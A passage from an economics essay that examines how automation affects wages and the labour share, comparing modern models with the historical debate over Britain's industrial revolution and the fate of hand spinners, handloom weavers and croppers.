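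However, a much smaller increase in capital is enough to prevent a fall in pay. With a labour share of 30 percent, 11 units of capital per worker keep the wage at 2.95. The wage in the worked example therefore falls only if capital per worker grows by less than about 10 percent while machines take over half of people's tasks.

Caselli and Manning's theorem concerns average pay, and they note that most workers could still lose, though at least one type of worker must gain. All workers gain if they can move freely between occupations, because pay differences between occupations then stay the same and all wages rise together. The theorem also requires labour to be the only input whose supply cannot expand. If robots needed a rare earth, for example, its owners could collect the gains instead.

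### When capital becomes more expensive

Simon had noticed the weak point in the argument, which was that the wage could fall if the new method made capital scarce and interest rates rose sharply. In the numerical example above, if the interest rate rises from 10 to 15 percent, the wage under the new method is only 1.11, slightly less than workers earned before.

Caselli and Manning see no clear reason for such a rise. In standard models, the long-run interest rate depends on economic growth and on how patient people are, and automation need not change their patience. Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2022), in *Uneven Growth*, propose a reason. In their model, people sometimes lose their fortunes, for example because a business fails or an heir spends everything. Other people then have to build up new wealth, starting with nothing but their wages. If automation makes capital more important, they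 have to save faster, and they do so only for a higher return. In the long run the return is

*r* = ρ + *p* × σ × α

where ρ measures impatience, *p* is how often people lose their fortunes, σ is how reluctant they are to postpone consumption, and α is the capital share after depreciation. If nobody ever loses a fortune, *p* is zero, the return stays constant and the average wage rises, as Caselli and Manning found. If *p* is large enough, the average wage falls permanently.

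A small rise in the return can be enough, because any productivity gain must go to either labour or capital:

productivity gain = labour share × wage growth + capital share × growth in the hire price of capital

Moll and colleagues simulate American automation between 1980 and 2014, assuming that machines did each automated task 30 percent more cheaply. In the simulation, output from the same amounts of labour and capital rises by 2.5 percent. Owners of capital receive all of this productivity gain if their return rises by a little under one percentage point.

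In the simulation, the return rises from 6.5 to 7.2 percent and output per worker rises by 11 percent. The labour share falls from 65.5 to 57 percent, a relative fall of 13 percent. The wage identity therefore implies that average pay is about 3 percent lower (1.11 × 0.87 = 0.97), which matches the model's figure for 2020. As capital accumulates further, the fall in pay shrinks to 1 percent.

This happens even though savers in the simulation respond strongly to higher returns, supplying roughly 50% more capital when the return rises by one percentage point. The result depends as much on the modest cost saving as on the supply of capital.

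The model predicts rising returns on wealth, but yields on government bonds have fallen for decades. Moll and colleagues reply that investors also own shares and businesses, and they estimate that the overall return on investors' wealth has risen by 0.5 to 2 percentage points since 1980. That supports their model, but returns could also have risen because firms gained the power to charge higher prices.

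The supply of capital could also shrink if people save mainly out of wages. Sachs and Benzell, in *A One-Sector Model of Robotic Immiserization*, show that more productive robots can raise output temporarily but then lower wages and consumption, because they reduce the demand for labour. As in Ricardo's example, how the economy does in the long run depends on who gets the income and what they do with it.

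### Automation aimed at well-paid jobs

In all these models, workers who lose a task can earn the same wage elsewhere. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025), in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, add jobs that pay rents, for instance because of a union, a licensing rule or an employer's wish to motivate staff. Employers compare the cost of a machine with the wage they actually pay, so among tasks that are equally easy to automate, they start with those that pay the highest rents.

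For a group of workers that does not compete with other groups, the change in average pay is

(1/λ) × (growth in output − δ) − (*m* − 1) × δ

where δ is the fraction of the group's work that machines take over and λ measures how easily one task can stand in for another. The first part contains the familiar productivity and displacement effects. The second is the loss of rents, and *m* compares rents in the automated jobs with the group's average. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that American workers displaced between 1980 and 2016 had been earning about 35 percent more than their alternatives paid. If such a group loses a tenth of its work, the loss of rents alone lowers its average pay by 3.5 percent.

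Replacing overpaid workers with machines can reduce total output. Employers hire until an additional worker brings in no more than the wage. Where the wage is high, they stop early, so another worker would add more there than in a low-paid job. Automating the high-paid jobs therefore moves people into jobs where they produce less. With a rent of 35 percent, a machine has to be about 26 percent cheaper than the worker (0.35/1.35) before total output rises, but the employer will buy it to save one percent.

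Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that cost savings from automation raised American productivity by 3 percent between 1980 and 2016, but that the inefficient loss of high-rent jobs offset 60 to 90 percent of this, leaving a net gain of only 0.3 to 1.3 percent. This could help explain how a country can automate a great deal yet gain little in productivity or typical pay.

Economists cannot observe rents directly, so the estimate depends on indirect signs. If automation destroys rents, it should hurt the higher-paid members of a group of similar workers more than the lowest-paid, who have no rent to lose. In the American data, the largest losses were between the 70th and 95th percentiles of pay within each group. Groups exposed to automation also moved out of industries and occupations that pay similar people more, and out of jobs that workers rarely quit. High pay in such jobs could also compensate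 for danger or reflect unmeasured skill, but the results hold up when Acemoglu and Restrepo control for working conditions and other factors.

Their conclusion about waste also requires that pay does not fall enough to save the jobs. The print worker in the earlier example earns £25 an hour, could get £18 elsewhere and faces a machine that costs £20 an hour. By offering to work for £19.50, the worker would undercut the machine and still earn more than in the next best job. If employers and workers always reached such deals, automation would waste nothing, but the threat of the machine would still cut this worker's pay by £5.50 an hour.

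### The threat of a machine

In *Robots or Workers?*, Leduc and Liu (2020) model this possibility. Firms and job seekers take time to find each other, so both gain when they meet, and they bargain over how to divide the gain. Each side's bargaining position depends on what it would have if talks failed. In the model, a firm that doesn't hire anyone may later be able to fill the vacancy with a robot.

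Suppose a worker would produce £30 an hour and could earn £18 elsewhere, while an empty post earns the firm nothing. The gain from hiring is £12, and if the firm and the worker split it equally, the wage is £24. Now suppose the firm could automate the post and make a profit of £4 an hour. The gain from hiring a person falls to £8, and the wage falls to £22. The worker still produces £30 an hour, so the labour share in this job falls from 80 to 73 percent.

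The option to automate also makes vacancies more valuable, so firms create more of them. Employment can therefore rise even as pay stagnates. This distinguishes the theory from simple displacement and would fit the United States in the late 2010s, when unemployment was very low and wages grew slowly.

Leduc and Liu fit their model to American data for 1985 to 2018. The ratio of vacancies to unemployed people fluctuated about 40 times as much as real wages, and their model reproduces this. Without automation, the model has the ratio fluctuating only about 9 times as much as wages. However, they don't measure the threat of automation directly, but infer it from its supposed effects on wages, jobs and productivity. Their model also concerns booms and recessions, so it offers less support for the larger claim in the San Francisco Fed's *Are Workers Losing to Robots?* (2019) that automation contributed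 substantially to a twenty-year fall in the labour share.

More direct evidence comes from comparing workers who face different threats. Arnoud (2019), in *Automation Threat and Wage Bargaining*, combined an American household survey with an index of how easily each occupation could be automated. He found that the threat of automation lowers wages, especially where unions are stronger. Byambasuren (2025), in *Automation Threat and Labor Market Power*, studied German manufacturing and compared regions by their industries' exposure to robots. Greater exposure increased employers' power over workers in routine jobs, but this effect appeared in parts of East Germany where unions were weaker.

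Unions can have two effects, which may explain why these findings seem to conflict. They win rents, which gives members more to lose from automation, but they may also help members defend those rents. Which effect is larger probably depends on how bargaining works, and German unions usually negotiate for a whole industry and region. Defending pay may also reduce employment. *Automation and occupational wage trends*, an OECD working paper, estimates that stronger union coverage would have protected the relative pay of routine occupations in the United States, but might have reduced their share of employment.

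It is also hard to separate the effect of threatened automation from the effect of machines that firms actually install. Both studies measure exposure by occupation or region, and some employers in each will have automated already. The cleanest test would follow pay in firms that could buy a new machine but haven't.

### Power over prices and power over pay

A firm's markup is the ratio of its price to its cost of producing one more unit. With constant returns to scale, the labour share equals labour's share of costs, including a normal return on capital, divided by the markup. If labour makes up 60 percent of costs, a markup of 1.10 gives a labour share of 54.5 percent and a markup of 1.25 gives 48 percent. A rise from the first markup to the second lowers the product wage, which is the wage divided by the price of the firm's output, by 12 percent even if the firm uses the same machines.

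A markup causes pay to lag behind productivity only if it is rising, though a high, constant markup still makes workers poorer. Caselli and Manning likewise find that new technology must benefit at least one type of worker if markups are constant, but could lower all wages if it weakens competition. In *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards*, Michael Barr (2026), a governor of the US Federal Reserve, describes how AI might do this. Developers with the most data and computing power can build better models, he points out, and AI then helps them to build the next ones, so a few firms might come to dominate the market and keep most of the gains. He also presents a scenario in which AI becomes cheap and ubiquitous.

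Employers can also have power over pay. Suppose four bakers earn £100 a day each, and the bakery must offer £105 to attract a fifth. If it has to pay everyone the same, hiring the fifth baker adds £125 to its daily wage bill, £105 for the new baker and £5 more for each of the other four. The bakery will hire the fifth baker only if that person brings in at least £125 a day, so the £105 wage is at most 84 percent of what the fifth baker adds.

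This kind of power also distorts automation. A machine that does the fifth baker's work for £120 a day saves the bakery £5, although it costs £15 more than the baker's wage. Acemoglu and Restrepo note that such power acts like a tax on hiring and so encourages too much automation. The excess automation results from low pay here, whereas with rents it resulted from high pay.

Byambasuren estimates that workers receive 79 cents of each additional euro they bring in at the average German manufacturer, and 89 cents at the median one. But employers' power in German manufacturing as a whole has fallen since 1997, even though Germany is one of the world's leading users of industrial robots. Robots may have increased some employers' power, but other forces evidently had a larger effect.

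### When customers get the gain

Competition between sellers works in the opposite direction. Even after Ricardo changed his mind about workers, he still held that the first user of a machine makes large profits until rivals copy it and the price falls to the new cost of production. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators kept only about 2 percent of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001.

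Most workers are also customers, so this is the strongest reason to expect technology to raise consumption wages in the long run. But Nordhaus's estimate does not show that workers as a group get the other 98 percent. Customers include people who live on profits and rents, and owners of ordinary capital can gain from a higher return even if inventors keep almost nothing.

### Telling the theories apart

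Nearly all of these theories predict a lower labour share, so evidence on prices, returns, investment and the pay of particular workers is more useful for telling them apart. Several mechanisms can also operate at once, for example when employers with power over pay buy machines that raise the return on capital.

| Theory | Labour share | Average real wage | What would point to it |
|---|---|---|---|
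| Automation with a fixed supply of capital | Falls | Can rise or fall | Returns rise steeply and capital per worker barely grows |
| Automation with plentiful capital | Falls | Rises | Investment booms and returns go back to their old level |
| Automation with costlier capital | Falls | Rises little, or falls | Returns stay higher for decades, even without higher markups |
| Loss of worker rents | Falls | Can fall | The better-paid members of exposed groups lose most |
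| Threat of automation | Falls | Can fall | Pay drops in firms that could automate but have not |
| Rising markups | Falls | Falls unless productivity offsets it | Prices fall by less than costs |
| Growing employer power | Falls | Falls unless productivity offsets it | Pay falls relative to what an additional worker brings in |
| Competition between sellers | No clear prediction | Rises for people who buy the product | Prices fall as far as costs |

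## British wages and output from 1760 to 1900

Britain mechanised first, so it has the longest record of what happened to pay afterwards. In 1845 Friedrich Engels described English industrialists growing rich on the misery of wage earners. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, estimated that output per worker rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while the average real wage rose by 12 percent. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90 percent and the real wage by 123 percent. Compounded over the full 120 years, output per worker rose by 177 percent and the real wage by 150 percent. Wages had therefore closed most of the gap by 1900, too late to benefit anyone who was working in 1780.

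A breakdown by period narrows the pause further. Allen's figures below are in percent a year. Growth in total factor productivity is the growth in output that increases in labour, capital and land do not explain.

| Period | Real wage | Output per worker | Due to total factor productivity | Due to capital per worker | Due to land per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.11 | −0.04 |
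| 1800–1830 | 0.00 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.13 | −0.19 |
| 1830–1860 | 0.86 | 1.12 | 0.94 | 0.37 | −0.19 |
| 1860–1900 | 1.61 | 1.03 | 0.89 | 0.30 | −0.16 |

Most of the gap between wages and output per worker opened between 1800 and 1830, when output per worker began to grow faster and wages did not grow. Wages had grown slightly faster than output per worker before 1800, and they grew nearly as fast after 1830.

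Allen puts the labour share at about 60 percent in the late eighteenth century, about 50 percent in the mid-nineteenth and 60 percent again around 1900. Capital's share rose from 20 to more than 40 percent by mid-century, while landowners' share fell. The profit rate (profits divided by the value of the capital stock) rose from about 10 percent to over 20 percent and stayed there until the First World War.

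### How Allen built the series

No government office measured average pay or national output in 1800, so Allen used historians' estimates. He took the money earnings of manual workers from the economic historian Charles Feinstein and divided them by an index of retail prices. He then added 14 percent to cover salaried and self-employed people, who earned more. For output before 1860, he used Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley's estimates for 1760, 1780, 1801, 1831 and 1860 and interpolated the years between. His pause ends in the middle of the gap between the 1831 and 1860 estimates.

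Nobody recorded total profits either. Allen calculated them as output minus wages and rents, so any error in wages or output also distorts his profit estimate. If wages are 55 percent of output and profits 27 percent, underestimating wages by 5 percent inflates profits by 10 percent. Business accounts provide a partial check. Cotton firms earned 9 to 13 percent a year after depreciation around 1800, and wool and worsted firms earned 12 to 16 percent in the 1850s. The wool and worsted returns are well below 20 percent, but about half of those firms' capital was trade credit, and Allen infers that their buildings and machines earned more than 20 percent.

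The 14 percent addition rests on the doubtful assumption that salaried and self-employed people remained a constant fraction of the workforce. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, cites Allen's later work on social tables, which are lists, compiled at the time, of the size and income of each social class. In those tables, the lower middle class grew from 8.6 percent of families in 1798 to 15.4 percent in 1846. The categories do not match exactly, but if better-paid workers became more common, a constant addition understates labour income at the end of the pause. Allen also made no allowance for a longer working year, which accounts for part of the rise in output per worker.

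### Why profits rose first

Allen's explanation begins with the inventions that became important to the whole economy after 1800, such as mechanical spinning and the steam engine. In his model, they make every worker more effective without moving any task from people to machines. This corresponds to a rise in *a* in the task model.

More effective workers need more capital to work with, and British employers could not easily use labour in its place. Allen estimates that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour was about 0.2 in 1810, so a 10 percent rise in wages relative to the cost of capital would have raised capital per worker by only 2 percent. Substitution was difficult partly because much investment went into housing and infrastructure for growing towns, which every new urban worker needed in roughly the same amount. Another reason is that most trades had only one kind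 of equipment to choose from. English weavers earned more than Indian weavers in the 1760s, yet both used similar looms.

With so low an elasticity, better technology can reduce pay. As the section on the task model explained, an improvement in labour lowers the wage if the elasticity is smaller than the capital share, which modern estimates almost rule out but Allen's easily satisfies. Leaving land aside and taking a capital share of 25 percent, the growth rates are related by

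wage growth = 1.25 × growth in capital per worker − 0.25 × growth in workers' effectiveness

In Allen's account, faster investment ended the pause in wage growth. In his calibration, effectiveness grew by 1.3 percent a year between 1801 and 1830 and by 1.4 percent afterwards, so technology barely accelerated. But his growth table implies that capital per worker grew by 0.37 percent a year in the first period and by 1.06 percent between 1830 and 1860. The formula then gives wage growth of about 0.1 percent a year in the first period and 1.0 percent in the second, close to the 0.00 and 0.86 percent in his data.

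The investment came out of profits. Household budgets suggest that workers on average saved nothing, while Allen estimates that capitalists saved 19.6 percent of their profits and landowners 13.8 percent of their rents. Total saving therefore rose as income shifted towards capitalists. Combined with Allen's income shares, these rates imply that the country saved 7.6 percent of its income in 1800 and 9.3 percent in 1840. By mid-century, capital was growing as fast as the effective workforce, and from then on wages could rise with productivity.

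Allen's account of Britain therefore fits the theories in which capital is scarce. Caselli and Manning assume that investors supply any amount of capital at a constant return, but in Allen's account nobody could finance the investment until profits had risen. The profit rate did not fall back once accumulation had caught up, though, so owners kept their higher return even when wages were growing.

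### What the model was fitted to

Allen fitted the model to the shares of labour, capital and land in 1770 and 1860, and adjusted the rate of technical progress until simulated output matched actual output. Because average pay equals the labour share times output per worker, these choices largely determine wages in those two years. The test of the model is therefore how well it matches the data between them. The simulated wage stays nearly flat and then starts rising at about the right time, and the simulated profit rate doubles between 1800 and 1840, as it does in the data. After 1860 the model still follows wages and shares, but with larger errors.

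This is a real test, but a weaker one than Allen suggests. He writes that he used no information about distribution between 1770 and 1860, yet he estimated the savings rates from income shares for 1770 to 1913. The labour shares he entered, 68 percent for 1770 and 58 percent for 1860, are also well above those in his historical series. He inferred the low elasticity, on which all his results depend, from the change in shares between those two years. If the labour share did not fall, the elasticity has to be re-estimated.

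Allen also ran the model under other assumptions. If productivity growth stays at its pre-industrial rate, the economy does not grow and inequality does not change. If the population does not grow, wages rise almost in step with output, without the pause, because the country does not have to house and equip millions more people.

### Did wages grow faster?

Gregory Clark has long argued that workers were the main winners of the Industrial Revolution. Clark (2005), in *The Condition of the Working Class in England, 1209-2004*, used the pay of building workers, and his price index yields much faster real wage growth than Feinstein's. In his later figures, real earnings rose by 46.5 percent between 1780 and 1840. Clark also estimates that output per person grew by only 29 percent between 1760 and 1860, compared with Crafts's estimate of 73 percent. Clark (2010), in *The macroeconomic aggregates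 for England, 1209–2008*, concludes from such figures that real wages grew faster than output per person.

The dispute over output is largely about national income in 1801, because a higher figure for that year implies less growth afterwards. Clark thinks that earlier historians put it too low because they underestimated tax evasion, and he cites rents from charity records as evidence. Allen replies that those rents come from new leases, which exceeded average rents during the wartime inflation. He adds that three contemporaries estimated national income at £204 million, £241 million and £243 million, close to the £232 million that Clark rejects. Newer data also support Allen here. In the series that Crafts now uses, output per worker rose by 64 percent between 1770 and 1860.

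In *Pessimism Preserved*, Allen combined what he considered the best components of Feinstein's and Clark's price indexes, and the result was much closer to Feinstein's. When he put Clark's wages into his model, the pause became shallower but did not vanish.

Historians usually know what a labourer earned per day but not how many days he worked, and many assume 250 a year. In *Unreal wages?*, Humphries and Weisdorf (2018) instead collected 6,800 payments to English men hired by the year, and valued their board and lodging at the price of a standard basket of goods. Dividing annual pay by day rates suggests that the working year grew from fewer than 150 days in the Middle Ages to well over 300 during the Industrial Revolution.

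Humphries and Weisdorf's series shows annual real earnings rising by 35 percent between 1780 and 1840, nearly three times Allen's figure. Crafts sees no good reason to prefer their pay data or Clark's, and points out that Feinstein had already estimated earnings rather than day rates. But even if Humphries and Weisdorf are right, a family that lived better because the father worked more days did not earn more for each day's work.

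Since these exchanges, Horrell (2023) has produced a new price index in *Household consumption and the consumer price index, England, 1260-1869*. She reconstructed a labouring family's budget at eight dates and let the weights change as people took to tea, sugar and printed cottons. Her index stays close to the older ones until the later eighteenth century, then diverges just as the period of the disputed pause begins. A fixed basket tends to exaggerate price rises in inflationary times, so some older series may understate real wages during the French wars. However, Horrell compares her index with Clark's and with the cost of Allen's fixed "respectability" basket, not with the index Allen used in *Engels' pause*.

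### Dear food, cheap cloth

Crafts accepts Feinstein's money wages and Allen's index of consumer prices, but disputes the conclusion about the labour share. He first corrects the headline figures. Allen's method should give a 39 percent rise in output per worker between 1780 and 1840, and Allen's own price index gives an 18 percent rise in real wages, rather than the 12 percent that comes from Feinstein's index. Crafts then replaces the old output figures with annual estimates that Stephen Broadberry and colleagues published in 2015. The method, described in Broadberry and van Leeuwen's *British Economic Growth and the Business Cycle, 1700-1870*, is to add up indicators of the volume of production in agriculture, industry and services, and use price indexes for each sector to obtain the value in money. This makes it possible to calculate a product wage. All three series below start at 100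 in 1770.

| Year | Output per worker | Consumption wage | Product wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1780 | 104.0 | 105.2 | 97.0 |
| 1800 | 113.8 | 109.3 | 104.2 |
| 1820 | 115.9 | 111.6 | 112.2 |
| 1840 | 143.9 | 127.1 | 139.8 |
| 1860 | 164.1 | 154.7 | 167.1 |

Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 38 percent. Wages rose by 21 percent relative to the prices of what workers bought (the consumption wage) and by 44 percent relative to the prices of what they produced (the product wage). Workers' purchasing power therefore rose much less than their output, even though their share of the value of that output did not fall. The two wage measures diverged because manufactures, especially cotton cloth, became much cheaper, while working families spent most of their money on farm products. Many buyers of the cheaper cloth lived abroad. Between 1801 and 1840, the price of British exports relative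 to imports fell by 44 percent, so foreign customers received part of the gain from British machinery.

The labour share has to be calculated from product wages, but Allen used consumption wages because he had no suitable price index for output. The table compares the resulting labour shares with those in Clark and Crafts, and with those Allen derived from social tables in 2019.

| Labour share (%) | 1770 | 1800 | 1840 | 1860 |
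|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allen, *Engels' pause* | 56.5 | 55.8 | 49.0 | 44.4 |
| Allen's social tables | 59.1 (1759) | 56.6 (1798) | 56.6 (1846) | 55.1 (1867) |
| Clark | 58.4 | 57.7 | 64.5 | 65.1 |
| Crafts | 61.0 | 55.8 | 59.2 | 60.2 |

Only the series in *Engels' pause* shows labour's share of income falling steeply after 1800, and Allen's own social tables do not support that fall. Humphries and Weisdorf likewise find that labour's share dropped below 60 percent in early industrialisation and then recovered to 65 percent. Crafts finds a large shift of income from landowners to capitalists. Between 1770 and 1860, rents fell from 21.8 to 8.5 percent of output and profits rose from 17.2 to 31.3 percent.

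Allen had anticipated part of this objection. Using current prices, which avoid the problem of choosing an index, he found that the labour share fell from 50 percent in 1801 to 45 percent in 1841. Crafts's figures are also imprecise. A 5 percent error in the price index for output would move his labour share for 1840 by three percentage points, and his share rises from 59.2 to 65.3 percent and falls back to 60.2 within twenty years, which looks more like measurement error than real change. A modest fall is therefore still possible, but one as large as Allen reported in 2009 now looks unlikely.

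Allen's model sets pay equal to the output that an additional worker produces, so it predicts the product wage. Allen, however, compared the prediction with consumption wages. If Crafts is right, the model reproduces a pause that did not occur in product wages.

Crafts also argues that there were few gains to share. Output per worker was only 16 percent higher in 1820 than in 1770, despite fifty years of famous inventions. He estimates that total factor productivity grew by 0.38 percent a year between 1800 and 1830, roughly half of Allen's estimate, and by 0.64 percent a year over the next thirty years. Even in 1851, textiles, metals and machine-making employed just 13.4 percent of workers. Steam added about 0.02 percentage points to annual growth in output per worker between 1800 and 1830, 0.2 points in the following two decades and 0.4 points between 1850 and 1870. In the journal version,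 Crafts (2022) reaches the same conclusions and advises economists to look elsewhere for an example of rapid labour-saving progress badly reducing labour's share of income.

Other recent work also finds a slow start. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021, revised 2024) estimates that English productivity grew by 2 percent a decade between 1600 and 1800 and 5 percent a decade between 1810 and 1860. *The sources of British economic growth since the industrial revolution* (Crafts, 2023) dates the peak of nineteenth-century productivity growth to the century's third quarter. *British Economic Growth and Development* (Broadberry, 2024) estimates that output per person grew by 0.48 percent a year between 1700 and 1870. *British business cycles, 1270–1870* (Broadberry, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) still uses annual estimates built up from production.

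### War, the Corn Laws and population

If food prices explain much of the pause, it matters why food was expensive. Some historians point to bad harvests and the Napoleonic Wars at the beginning of the century, and to the Corn Laws, which restricted grain imports until 1846. After 1870, cheap American grain lowered food prices. Allen argues that these events may have been incidental because his model produces both the stagnation and the recovery without them. That does not follow, because a model can fit the data while leaving out a real cause, particularly when the wages it is meant to match have already been divided by the price of bread.

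Population growth is a better-supported explanation for slow wage growth, and both sides accept that it mattered. It accelerated from 0.36 percent a year between 1700 and 1770 to 1.13 percent between 1770 and 1820. Crafts calculates that, going by earlier experience, such an increase would have cut real wages by about a quarter, but they rose by 12 percent. In *Considering the Counterfactual*, Crafts and Mills (2022) estimate that the English economy could support population growth of 0.4 percent a year without wages falling before 1760, and 1.5 percent afterwards. They attribute most of the slow wage growth to a surge in population that the economy did not cause. They also calculate that the same surge before the Industrial Revolution would have been catastrophic for pay, which implies that new technology kept wages from collapsing.

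Allen objects that population grew just as fast after 1860, when wages were rising strongly, so population growth cannot be the whole explanation. But his own simulation without population growth is compatible with Crafts and Mills's result. They disagree mainly about whether the technology of the time held wages down or supported them.

### Dating the pause and explaining it

The wage series are most reliable on the timing of growth. In Crafts's smoothed version of Allen's index, the average manual worker's real wage grew by only 0.15 percent a year between 1800 and 1830, then by about 1 percent a year over the next three decades. Even Clark's index includes a pause in growth.

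That timing fits poorly with the idea that machines in general depress pay, since wages began to rise just as steam power and railways spread. It could fit an account in which early machines were so-so automation and later ones saved far more, or Allen's account, in which investment took decades to catch up. It could also fit if population and food prices caused most of the pause and machinery had little to do with it. These explanations are hard to separate because everything changed within the same few decades in one country, and there is no comparable Britain without power looms. Allen's simulations provide such a comparison, but relying on it requires accepting his model.

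National averages also hide what happened to the people whose work machines took over. Crafts finds no lasting fall in the labour share, but calls the effect of mechanisation on some workers devastating and gives handloom weavers as the most notorious example.

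## Spinners, croppers and weavers: case histories from the Luddite period

Handloom weavers are the best-known casualties of the Industrial Revolution, but hand spinners, a much larger group, began losing their work a generation earlier. From about 1770, spinning machines replaced hundreds of thousands of women and children who had made yarn at home. Weavers prospered from the cheap yarn for about twenty years before their pay collapsed. Two smaller trades, the croppers of Yorkshire and the framework knitters of the East Midlands, did most of the machine breaking that made the Luddites famous, although the knitters worked on a type of machine that was more than two hundred years old.

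### Hand spinners

Before mechanisation, merchants delivered wool, flax or cotton to women's homes and paid them by the pound for spinning it into yarn. Women fitted this around farm work and did most of it in winter. James Hargreaves's spinning jenny, which let one person spin several threads at once, appeared in the 1760s, and Richard Arkwright's water frame and Samuel Crompton's mule soon followed. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, cite estimates that spinning 100 pounds of cotton took 2,000 hours of labour with the mule of 1780 and 300 hours with the power-assisted mules of about 1795. Mechanisation reached cotton spinning before wool and flax.

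Nobody counted the hand spinners, so historians estimate their number by dividing the amount of fibre Britain processed by the amount one spinner could process. Writers at the time thought a sturdy woman could spin a pound a day. Humphries and Schneider (2019), in *Spinning the Industrial Revolution*, found that most spinners produced less than half that. Lower output per spinner implies more spinners, and they cite a range of 1.18 to 1.38 million for the 1770s. Schneider, in *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology*, uses a more conservative figure of about 700,000, or 8 percent of the British population. Even that would probably make spinning the country's largest employment outside farming.

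Using more than 2,500 records of earnings, Humphries and Schneider found that most spinners earned only 3 or 4 pence a day, far below the 8 to 12 pence that some historians had accepted for the mid-eighteenth century. A woman could barely live on it. Pay may have been low partly because merchants in many places acted as a cartel, which would make spinning an early case of employers' power over pay. But the money could keep a poor family off parish relief, especially in winter.

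Machines reduced what hand spinners earned for their work before replacing them entirely. *The Industrial Revolution*, an older economic history, describes a 1790s report from Pucklechurch in Gloucestershire that machines were pushing out the less skilled spinners and merchants wanted finer thread from the rest. Finer thread takes longer to spin, so women who earned a fixed rate per pound of thread had to do more work for the same money.

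Schneider compares descriptions of English villages from about 1770 with replies that 1,563 parishes sent to the Poor Law Commission in 1834. Around 1770, women could find work almost everywhere. In 1834, 34 percent of parishes reported little or irregular work for women and 14 percent reported none. Nineteen percent reported only seasonal work, including some of the parishes already counted in the 34 percent. Among places in both sources, more than 40 percent had spinning around 1770, and none reported it in the 1830s.

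These replies describe conditions in a parish but contain no counts of people. Farms were also hiring fewer women by then, so machines did not cause all of the unemployment. But respondents in several parishes mentioned the loss of spinning without being asked about it.

Humphries and Schneider estimate that spinning mills in the 1790s paid about twice the average for hand spinning. But the early mills stood beside rivers in the Peak District and Lancashire, far from most of the women who had lost work, and many relied on orphans whom parishes sent as apprentices. By 1851, less than 1 percent of the population worked in the factory jobs that the new machines had created, and men and boys held more than half of those jobs. Joyce Burnette notes that in a few places women could turn to straw-plaiting or lace-making instead. Lacemakers in Bedford earned 6 shillings a week in the late eighteenth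 century, about 50 percent more than women earned on farms, until a lace machine invented in 1809 undercut them too.

Most economists of the time did not notice any of this. After riots against spinning machines in Lancashire in 1779, workers there stopped resisting the machines because those displaced soon found other work in the growing cotton trade. The historians J. L. and Barbara Hammond, whom Acemoglu and Johnson quote, wrote that economists came to expect every new machine to be similarly painless. If Schneider is right, the economists were generalising from the one region where weaving was booming.

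### Handloom weavers

Spinning machines at first raised the demand for weavers, because automating one step made the next step more valuable. Weaving was easy to learn and a loom cost little, so thousands of people took it up, including many former spinners. The number of cotton handloom weavers rose from 108,000 in 1788 to 184,000 in 1806. Some accounts of their best years describe earnings of 40 shillings for a four-day week, while a parliamentary committee in 1835 put weekly income at nearly 27 shillings for 1797 to 1804.

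Acemoglu and Johnson use the figures below. Pay is in pence a week, and the last row combines estimates for 1830 to 1833.

| Year | Handloom weavers | Power looms | Weaver's pay | Factory worker's pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1806 | 184,000 | hardly any | 240 | 121 |
| 1813 | 212,000 | 2,400 | – | – |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 14,150 | 99 | 124 |
| 1830–33 | 240,000 | 100,000 | 75 | – |

Between 1806 and 1820, weavers' money pay fell by 59 percent. They went from earning twice as much as cotton factory workers to earning a fifth less, even though most factory workers were women and children. The 1835 committee calculated how many pounds of flour, oatmeal, potatoes or meat a weaver's weekly income would buy. The average for the four foods fell from 281 pounds in 1797–1804 to 103 pounds in 1818–1825. Weavers had a reason to exaggerate because they were petitioning for help, but the Hammonds found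 similar accounts from people who had no sympathy for them.

The dates of the collapse do not fit well with Acemoglu and Johnson's view that the power loom was its main cause. Even if pay had peaked at only 27 shillings, it was down by a quarter in 1806, when people still wove almost all cotton cloth by hand. In 1813 there was about one power loom for every 90 handloom weavers, and the power looms of the previous decade had hardly been faster than a handloom weaver. Acemoglu and Johnson's average for the whole cotton industry in 1815 implies that weavers earned about 13 shillings and 9 pence that year, nearly a third less than in 1806.

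A better explanation for the early fall in weavers' pay is that too many people had entered an easy trade while war repeatedly closed export markets. The spinning machines probably contributed by sending displaced spinners into weaving. But by the mid-1820s, a power loom could do up to seven and a half times as much as a handloom, and cheap factory cloth then kept weavers' pay from recovering.

Low pay in turn slowed the spread of the power loom. According to *The Industrial Revolution*, weavers of the cheaper cloths earned so little that employers saved almost nothing by using power looms, which made the power loom so-so automation for those cloths. For a report published in 1840, an investigator named Hickson visited a factory with 620 power looms and was surprised to hear that cotton handlooms were almost as numerous as ever. Handloom weaving therefore declined over decades, during which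 weavers worked up to 16 hours a day, six days a week.

The historian David Landes thought handloom weavers stayed in their trade because they were too attached to their independence to accept factory discipline. E. P. Thompson, in *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963), described what they would have given up: a household in which children wound bobbins, everyone could talk or sing at work, and the family chose its own mealtimes. But in 1820, factories offered only about 11,000 weaving jobs, while there were 240,000 handloom weavers, so most could not have moved to a factory. Preference can better explain why weavers stayed after factories began to expand quickly in the 1820s.

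### Croppers and framework knitters

Croppers finished woollen cloth by raising its surface fibres and cutting them level with heavy hand shears. A careless cropper could ruin an expensive piece, and the few thousand men in the Yorkshire trade had a strong union. Around 1800 they could earn about 30 shillings a week. Like the print worker in the earlier example, they probably earned a rent, so they had more to lose than most workers if a machine replaced them.

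Two machines threatened the croppers. The gig mill raised the fibres, and the shearing frame moved the shears mechanically, so a less skilled person could do the cutting. A Tudor law prohibited gig mills, and the croppers spent years trying to get the courts and Parliament to enforce it. Parliament suspended the old woollen laws in 1803 and repealed them in 1809.

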